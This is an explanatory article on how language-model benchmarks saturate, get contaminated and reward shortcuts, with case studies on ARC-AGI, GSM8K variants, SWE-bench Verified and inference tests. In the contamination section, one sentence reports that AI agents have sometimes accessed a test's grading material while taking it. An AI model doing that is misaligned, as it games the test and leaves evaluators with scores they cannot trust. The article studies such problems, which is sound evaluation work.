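| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI's scores) | 198 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

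LiveCodeBench goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all. When Akhtar and colleagues ran the same check on all their benchmarks, only 18.3% kept the same label, although their order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The index also leaves out half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. Because nobody knows the true ceiling, they use the best observed score instead, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation, but they have to judge that from the scores, because the index would be the same if the top models were near the true ceiling.

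### What 60 benchmarks show

The study applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. Most were drawn from those that appeared in at least five of the reports large developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public. By the index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, though this count is rough because the labels depend so much on √n.

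The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression on all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects, though the effect of size is partly due to the index's formula, which gives a lower value when n is larger. Citation count made no significant difference once the analysis allowed for age, and multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free-form answers.

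Tests written by experts seem to last longer, which is the most useful finding for designers. They were less saturated than other tests of similar age, and a few, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, had not saturated despite years of use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowd-sourced tests were older on average, making them hard to compare fairly, and experts may write harder questions.

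Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test questions doesn't help, and their slides presenting the study list private test sets under the heading "Myth Busting". But the study had almost no chance of detecting a benefit, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, since four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

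Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether hiding questions works, because scores on a valid test also bunch near the top once models master the task. The main reason to hide questions is to prevent contamination, so that people have better reason to believe a high score. The study does support the weaker claim that designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful for ranking models.

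### Human level as a ceiling

A benchmark can keep separating models long after they pass human performance, which people often treat as the top of the scale. On GPQA Diamond, experts scored 81.3% according to LabIndex, and Vals AI's table lists 65 models above that, spread over 14 points. This is one reason Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation. "Human level" can also mean quite different things, as the two ARC-AGI grid-puzzle tests show.

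The organisers of ARC-AGI-1 base their figure for human performance on two people who tried the 100 private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that the two scored 97% and 98%, and solved every task between them. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through an online marketplace for small jobs and paid them $10 to try, in most cases, five of the public tasks. On the harder half of those tasks, people solved 60.2% on average when allowed two attempts. About ten people tried each task, and for 97.8% of these harder tasks, at least one of them succeeded within two attempts. The same answers therefore give a human level of 60% or 98%, depending on whether one averages people's results or counts a task as solved when anyone solved it.

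The average is also uncertain, because about a quarter of the people who worked on the harder tasks dropped out. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the average with three attempts, 64.2%, could be between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done. Estimates of the time people need differ even more. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, but these participants took four to seven minutes per attempt.

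ARC-AGI-2's organisers tested 407 members of the public, and the human score of 100% they report follows from how they chose the tasks. Chollet and colleagues explain that a candidate task went forward only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. If ten people try a puzzle that only one person in five can solve, there is a 62% chance that two or more succeed, so most puzzles this hard would get into the test and count towards the 100%.

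A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that the official leaderboard listed this 100% beside 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which makes the newer test look slightly easier for people. The post calculates from a chart in the organisers' paper that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private task solved it, a success rate of 53% or lower.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a benchmark is saturated. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at its most expensive setting, and GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

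| Model and test | Human baseline | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 (88%) | Better of two panel members: 98% | Ten points below human level |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 (88%) | Average crowd worker, two attempts: 60% | Far above human level |
| GPT-5.2, ARC-AGI-2 (52.9%) | At least two people solved each task: 100% | About half of human level |
| GPT-5.2, ARC-AGI-2 (52.9%) | Estimated average tester: 53% or lower | At human level |

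These comparisons are rough, because the people and the models often worked on different sets of tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 average probably also understates what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard ones, and the organisers counted a task as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds.

The two-person rule is good evidence about the ceiling because it shows that people can find the intended answer, but it is a poor way to compare a model with people. The average human score is better for that comparison, provided that both get the same tasks and the same number of attempts.

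### What to do with a saturated benchmark

Vals AI retired GPQA Diamond, a sensible decision if the purpose is to rank new models. But a saturated test can still be useful for catching failures, since a new model that scored 80% on it would clearly have something wrong with it. Retiring a benchmark is harder when regulations name it. Akhtar and colleagues warn in their slides that officials often can't update the benchmarks named in regulations as fast as they become outdated.

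Another option is to remove or correct the faulty questions. This raises the ceiling, but it may take several rounds. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search of GSM8K, a grade-school maths test that another team had already cleaned. An expert, guided by a statistical method that flags suspicious questions, found 16 more invalid ones. Some answer keys in GSM8K treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year. Removing questions also increases the sampling error because the test is shorter, and the remaining questions may still be too easy to separate the best models.

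Developers often replace a saturated test with a harder one. For example, they followed MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. But harder questions are slow and expensive to write and check, and the new test may not measure quite the same ability.

Evaluators may also be able to learn more from the old test by reading how the models reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tested this on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. In each field, the researchers classed a question as easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They used the remaining questions to measure each new model's real ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. They then tried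 to predict that ability using only transcripts of the easy questions that the new model had answered correctly.

The best method was to have a language model compare transcripts from two models and judge which model showed more ability. Comparisons with older models of known ability then placed the new model on the scale. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. Every answer in the transcripts was correct, so the best guess from scores alone was that each new model was as able as the average older one. That guess had a mean squared error of 1.37.

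The improvement is real, but squaring the errors exaggerates it. In ordinary units, the typical miss fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The guess is also easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones, and extending the recent trend would probably beat it too. The gain was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, and not statistically significant in science or mathematics. Simpler approaches, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or having the judge score each transcript separately, did not do significantly better than the guess when the four fields were combined.

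Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the predictions three to four times worse in every field except mathematics. This matters because companies often keep it secret. Still, even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the guess for all six closed models that the researchers tried on coding.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering entered the comparison. In mathematics, the judge greatly underestimated five such models, with an error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only reduced the error to 3.37. An evaluator who relied on transcripts would have missed the largest jump in ability in the period studied.

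## Checking for material learned before the test

A model can also score highly on a well-designed, unsaturated test because its training data included the test material. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, where researchers publish most benchmarks, along with papers, code and discussion about them. How much this undermines a score depends on exactly what the training data contained.

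### What a model may have seen

GSM8K, the test of grade-school maths, has a question about James, who writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. It asks how many pages he writes in a year, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Training data could help a model with this question in three ways:

- It could contain the question itself, so that the model answers 624 from memory.
- It could contain a close copy, such as a question about Maria, who writes four-page letters to three friends. The model may then know that it should multiply all the numbers together, and again by 52, without having worked out why.
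- It could contain thousands of other short arithmetic stories with whole-number answers. The model has then practised the test's format and style, but has never seen this problem.

Contamination includes learning a test's exact questions or close copies of them beforehand, but not practicing the test's format. People disagree about whether practicing the format is a fault.

Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test. These searches usually look for long runs of identical words, so they can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders seldom have the data, so they examine the model's behaviour instead. They can show it part of a question and see whether it recalls the rest. They can change the names and numbers in a question, since a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong when the new numbers change the answer. They can also write new questions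 of the same kind, where remembering the old ones is little help.

| Check | Exact questions | Close copies | Practice on the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for overlaps | Finds them | Finds some | Misses it |
| Ask the model to recall withheld text | Finds them if the model memorised them | Mostly misses them | Mostly misses it |
| Change the names and numbers | Finds their effect on the score | Misses it if the model learned the recipe | Misses it |
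| Write fresh questions of the same kind | Finds their effect on the score | Finds their effect on the score | Misses it |

All four checks concern what a model learned before the test. But AI agents can run commands and use the internet, and they have sometimes accessed a test's grading material while taking the test.

### Fresh questions: GSM1k

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, applied the fresh-question check to GSM8K in 2024. Its annotators wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match the original (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would bring a profit of $24.

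The annotators worked without language models. Each looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved it without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded the problem if the two answers differed, which removed about a third of the 2,108 drafts. After a further audit, the team dropped more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

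The comparison works only if GSM8K and the new set, GSM1k, are equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 from GSM1k. These groups are too small to rule out a small difference in difficulty, but the results don't suggest that the new problems are harder.

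Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models. This table gives some of the models' scores and how much each changed when the researchers repeated the test with a different prompt.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) | Change with the other prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
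| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

With the standard prompt, which included worked examples from GSM8K's own training questions, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on the new problems, by the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one or two. So some models clearly had an unfair advantage on GSM8K, but it is harder to say which. With the other prompt, which used examples from elsewhere, 12 models did significantly worse, and only five of them were among the original 17.

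The strongest models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. Models that did worse on the new problems still kept most of their score. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost about six points but solved half of the new problems, which it can't have memorised.

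### Does memorisation explain the drop?

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models that fell most had memorised GSM8K. For each model they calculated

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th word or word fragment of the test text, p is the probability the model assigns to it given the text before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. A higher value means that the text is more predictable to the model, as it would be if it had been in the training data. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This correlation is fairly weak, but it suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop.

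Some models don't fit this explanation. Math-Shepherd's score fell by seven points, although the model assigned a relatively low probability to the text of GSM8K. Its developers trained it using a second model that graded each step of its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this grading exposed it to information about GSM8K's solutions but not to the questions. Developers can also gain an advantage by collecting training problems that resemble a benchmark, or by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

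Llemma's developers published the models' training data and found a few GSM8K questions in it, yet the models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore a reason to check whether a score is inflated, but it does not show that the score is inflated or by how much.

### Changed names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. A template for the question about James would replace his name and the numbers with variables and list the values each could take. Some templates also need conditions, for instance to keep the answer a whole number.

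Most of the 25 models did worse on the altered questions. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% on the 100 originals to 41.4%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores changed less. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the drops as a possible sign of contamination. They also proposed that language models try to reproduce the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically.

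The evidence for these drops is weaker than it looks. The study's significance test treats each model's score on the originals as exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points for a model that gets 87% of them right. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to the test in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant on the critics' assumptions. The published scores also appear to contain copying errors. For example, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical results on the altered questions, to the decimal, but differ by 13 points on the originals.

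Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using an analysis that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The altered questions also had larger numbers than the originals, although Apple's team had tried to avoid this. When the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers, about half of the eight changes were no longer significant.

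For five of the eight models, the change was also no longer significant under any of four other prompts. Two of these prompts reworded the worked examples, and two asked the model to write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. A test with 100 templates can miss a real drop of a few points, so these results don't rule out a drop in the other models. But they suggest that changing the numbers lowered scores for only some small models, and partly because the arithmetic was harder.

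The largest score drops in the Apple study came from adding an irrelevant clause to a question. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, although small kiwis still count. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions like this.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this part of the study in March 2026, retesting GPT-4o along with two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones, with clauses written by a language model. Scores fell by about as much as in the original study. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers. When another language model filtered out the questions with such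 clauses, leaving 117, scores fell by two points at most, which is within the margin of error. The filter was strict, but a looser one that kept 36% of the questions gave the same result.

Neither GSM1k nor GSM-Symbolic is good evidence about current models. Both found lower scores on new or altered grade-school problems mostly in small models from 2023 and 2024. The best models of that time already did about as well on those problems as on the originals.

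### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is harder to avoid in coding, where test questions often come from public software projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 such projects, all written in Python. For each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the code as it was before the project's programmers fixed it. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests it can't see. Some of these tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

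SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability in model announcements. Scores rose quickly at first, but in the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

To find out why progress had slowed, the company looked at 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details missing from the problem report. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentions. In another, the programmers had fixed three problems at once, so the tests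 check all three fixes, but the report describes only one of the problems.

These faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, since a model might guess a missing detail, but there was little room left for real improvement.

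Some models seemed to know details that the tasks didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involves Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark. Either way, it passed because it knew how Django's programmers had solved the problem.

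OpenAI also tested recall directly. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A further model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models tested this way, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after a short hint. This is the weakest of the examples, because the hint described what the fix should do, and a good programmer could have guessed much of the code.
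- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment in the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the problem report and the fix, including the line numbers.

A model could hardly guess a comment's wording or the contents of a numbered task, so these results are strong evidence that the models had seen the material before the test. But they are only examples, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall or how much their scores would fall without those tasks. The case for retiring the benchmark doesn't depend on either figure, because near the maximum score, a model that remembers the fixes can gain points that a better programmer can't. A higher score is therefore no longer good evidence of better programming.

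OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it found some milder contamination there too.

### ARC-AGI's public tasks and colour code

ARC-AGI is better protected than SWE-bench because its official scores come from tasks that the organisers have never published. But the organisers do publish training tasks, and developers use them. When a preview of OpenAI's o3 set record scores on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles.

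The rules allowed OpenAI to train o3 on the public training tasks, which exist to show solvers the format and the core knowledge they will need. The semi-private tasks follow different rules from the public ones, so this training can't have given o3 the answers, though it may have made such puzzles more familiar. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that the foundation had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the score. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different model, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect either.

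The preview's scores offer a rough check for memorised answers. At its cheaper setting, it solved 82.8% of the 400 published evaluation tasks and 75.7% of the 100 semi-private ones. Memorisation would produce a gap in that direction. But the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance. The two sets may also differ in difficulty.

A year later, the organisers found clearer evidence that a model knew the format. They give language models each puzzle as rows of digits that stand for colours, without mentioning ARC or saying which digit is which colour. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, both correct. Even someone who knew the ten colours would have only a one in 90 chance of guessing both matches.

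This evidence shows that the model recognised the format from its training. It doesn't show that the model had seen any secret puzzle or that Google trained it for the test on purpose, since the colour code appears in public code and papers. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate. They believe it helps models solve the puzzles, but can't say by how much.

Keeping test puzzles secret is no longer enough to rule out help from material learned before the test. Secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers, which was enough when models could do little beyond what they had memorised. Newer models can adapt to tasks slightly different from those they know. If the secret puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model that has studied a great deal of public material may be able to solve them, and will then look better at handling unfamiliar problems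 than it is.

### Synthetic puzzles

Developers can train on puzzles they generate themselves as well as the public ones. re-arc is a set of programs that produce endless new examples of the rules in ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. In another project, BARC, a language model wrote programs for new rules. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, trained its model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on synthetic puzzles.

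A short list of parts can produce a very large number of rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a simple puzzle language in which each rule picks out an object, changes it and draws the result. The language has 50 ways to pick the object, such as taking the largest, 48 ways to change it and 27 ways to draw the result. A final setting determines whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same object. That makes 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 rules from 127 parts. A model can learn the parts from a small share of these rules. If a secret puzzle happens to use the same parts, it will be a new combination of things the model has practised many times.

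Searching for overlaps would not reveal this kind of preparation. Nguyen and Trinh expanded their language and used it to build 12,000 rules. They compared a puzzle for each rule with 19,721 existing puzzles, including the published ARC-AGI tasks, and found no matches, even after allowing for rotations, reflections and changes of colour. A model trained on these puzzles would count as uncontaminated by the usual definition.

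But the number of puzzles matters less than how closely they resemble the real ones. Nguyen and Trinh started with a released NVARC model that averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Further training on 1,920 real task records raised its average to 31.72%. A version trained on those records plus 95,993 synthetic puzzles scored 28.61%, and no version trained with synthetic puzzles beat the one trained only on real tasks. Identical runs typically differ by about two points, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the synthetic puzzles produced no large gain.

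One likely reason is that the synthetic puzzles looked different from ARC-AGI-2's. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic examples, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. The NVARC model had also already trained on a large number of synthetic puzzles, so the experiment measures the value of adding more and gives little evidence about the value of the first million.

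### Practice as preparation

One may reply that students also prepare for exams by working through past papers, and few people think this makes their results meaningless. Practice can even make a test more accurate, because students who are used to the format are less likely to lose marks by misreading the instructions.

This reply holds when the score is meant to show that a model can do tasks like those it was trained on. A company that wants help with Python projects has no reason to mind that a model was trained on thousands of other Python projects, as long as the training data didn't include the test solutions. The reply also holds for comparisons between models that have had similar training on such tasks, as in the *Train-before-Test* experiment.

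Practice before the test matters when the score is meant to show how well a model handles something unfamiliar, which is the purpose of ARC-AGI. Chollet's formula counts relevant practice as experience, which lowers the intelligence that a given score implies. Practice can also leave less of the solution for the model to find by itself, which lowers the implied intelligence further.

The amount of practice also matters. Students can use past papers without undermining an exam partly because they have time for only a few dozen, too few to cover every kind of question. The people who tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles needed no training. Spending one minute on each of NVARC's 3.26 million samples would take a person more than six years of continuous work. Comparing NVARC's score with a human score still fairly shows how well each solves the puzzles, but it gives little evidence of how quickly each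 would learn a new kind of puzzle.

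## Checking for shortcuts in the questions

A model can do well on questions it has never seen and still lack the ability those questions are meant to test. The contamination checks would not catch Cleo, the pupil who adds only the units column, because she has memorised nothing.

Models pick up shortcuts because training adjusts them to give the right answers on a large set of examples, using any pattern that produces those answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions an image-recognition system that could recognise monkeys but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In its training pictures, guitars tended to appear with people, not monkeys. A test made of similar pictures would have the same pattern, so the system could pass it.

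Between 2017 and 2019, researchers working on language tests tried three ways of exposing shortcuts. They hid part of the question, wrote questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and rebuilt a test with the cues removed.

### Hiding part of the question

A test of natural language inference gives a system two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The system has to say whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, rules it out, or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. If so, a system that sees only the hypothesis should score little better than chance.

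Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from a test called SNLI. The classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later test with more varied texts, it got 52 to 54% right, compared with about 35%.

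The cues came from the online workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the true sentence was that at least three people were on the dock. The possible one was that she was selling sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one was that she was not taking money for them. Because many workers wrote this way, vague wording became a sign of a true hypothesis, an added purpose a sign of a possible one, and a negative a sign of a false one. The word "cat" also suggested a false hypothesis, probably because many premises described dogs.

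Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether three leading models relied on these cues. They called a question easy if the classifier had got it right and hard if it had not. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy questions and 72.7% on its hard ones. They concluded that the models depended heavily on the cues. This is probably true, but a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got every hard question wrong, and the best model got most of them right. The hard questions may also be harder for other reasons.

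The cues are still in the test, and later models can learn them too. ELECTRA-small, a newer language model, scored 69.37% from the hypothesis alone and 88.32% with both sentences, according to *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023). Having language models write the questions doesn't remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar ones in three sets of model-written hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

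If a model scores well when it sees only half of each question, a shortcut exists. To find out whether a particular model uses that shortcut, researchers need to test it on questions where the shortcut and the real ability lead to different answers.

### Questions on which the shortcut fails

McCoy and colleagues wrote such questions for inference tests. Suppose a model always answers that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. It will correctly answer that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it will wrongly give the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MultiNLI does little to correct a model that applies this rule, because the training examples include 2,158 where the rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it gives the wrong one.

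The new test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. Some pairs test narrower versions of it, such as the assumption that a premise implies every clause inside it. For instance, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept.

Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When the shortcut failed, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. One of them, Google's BERT, was then among the best language models and scored 84% on MultiNLI. Yet it was wrong on every pair of sentences that differed only in having the subject and object swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

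Scores this far below chance are better evidence of a shortcut than a fall to 50% would be. If the sentences were simply too hard for a model, its answers would be random and about half would be right. A model that is wrong almost every time must be consistently applying something like the shortcut. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Online workers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves of the test, so they were not making the models' mistake. Three language experts averaged 97%.

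These failures don't show that BERT was unable to understand the sentences. Other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training examples. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, which made it about 8% larger, most of the models did very well on HANS.

However, the models learned unevenly from the extra pairs. In one experiment, the researchers left passive sentences that do imply their hypothesis out of the training pairs, and BERT scored 0% on them. It may have learned that passive premises never imply anything. Training on such pairs can improve a model, and BERT also got better at a separate set of sentences comparing two things. But this training makes HANS less useful as a check, because a high score might reflect familiarity with the templates.

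*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied the same idea to SQuAD, a test with more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph, so a system might succeed by finding the phrase whose surrounding words best match the question. To detect such systems, Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

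One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. A leading model answered correctly at first, but after Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, it answered "Jeff Dean".

A program wrote most of these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question, added a made-up answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. This table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit for answers that share some words with the official one. The model averages cover 16 models.

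| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, chosen at random | Most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because people make occasional mistakes even on unchanged questions, so picking the worst of five results lowers anyone's score. In that column, people lost about three points and the models lost 29. The ranking also changed. The model with the best original score fell from 81.1 to 49.8, below another that fell from 78.5 to 56.0.

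Developers could also train models to ignore such sentences, especially since Jia and Liang always put them at the end. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a version with more varied distractions, meant to stop models from learning superficial clues. It also describes SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so a system has to recognise when even the best match is wrong.

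### From Winograd schemas to WinoGrande

The Winograd Schema Challenge was designed to avoid shortcuts. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing something about councils, protests and violence.

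Each question has a twin that differs by a word or two and has the opposite answer, and the test uses one of the two at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one twin and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The same is true of any cue that doesn't involve the changed words.

For several years the test looked very hard for machines. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions taken mostly from books. In 2019 the best score on the 273 standard questions rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

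The twin design doesn't rule out cues that involve the changed word. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a system can answer from word associations alone. Other researchers found 37 questions like this among the 273. But these questions can't explain a score of 90%, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average about 57%.

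Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that models were also using patterns too subtle for people to notice. They paid online workers to write a much larger test, and other workers checked the questions, leaving about 53,000. They then removed questions with a program that worked as follows:

1. A language model, given some training on 6,000 of the questions, converts each of the others into a list of numbers that represents its wording.
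2. The program trains 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 of these lists, to predict the answers to the rest.
3. It deletes up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers most often got right, provided that they were right at least 75% of the time.
4. It repeats the last two steps until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion.

Only 12,282 questions remained after the deletions. In one deleted pair, a monkey plays with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A system could work out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey likes. The best model scored 79.1% on the new test, compared with 94.0% for people.

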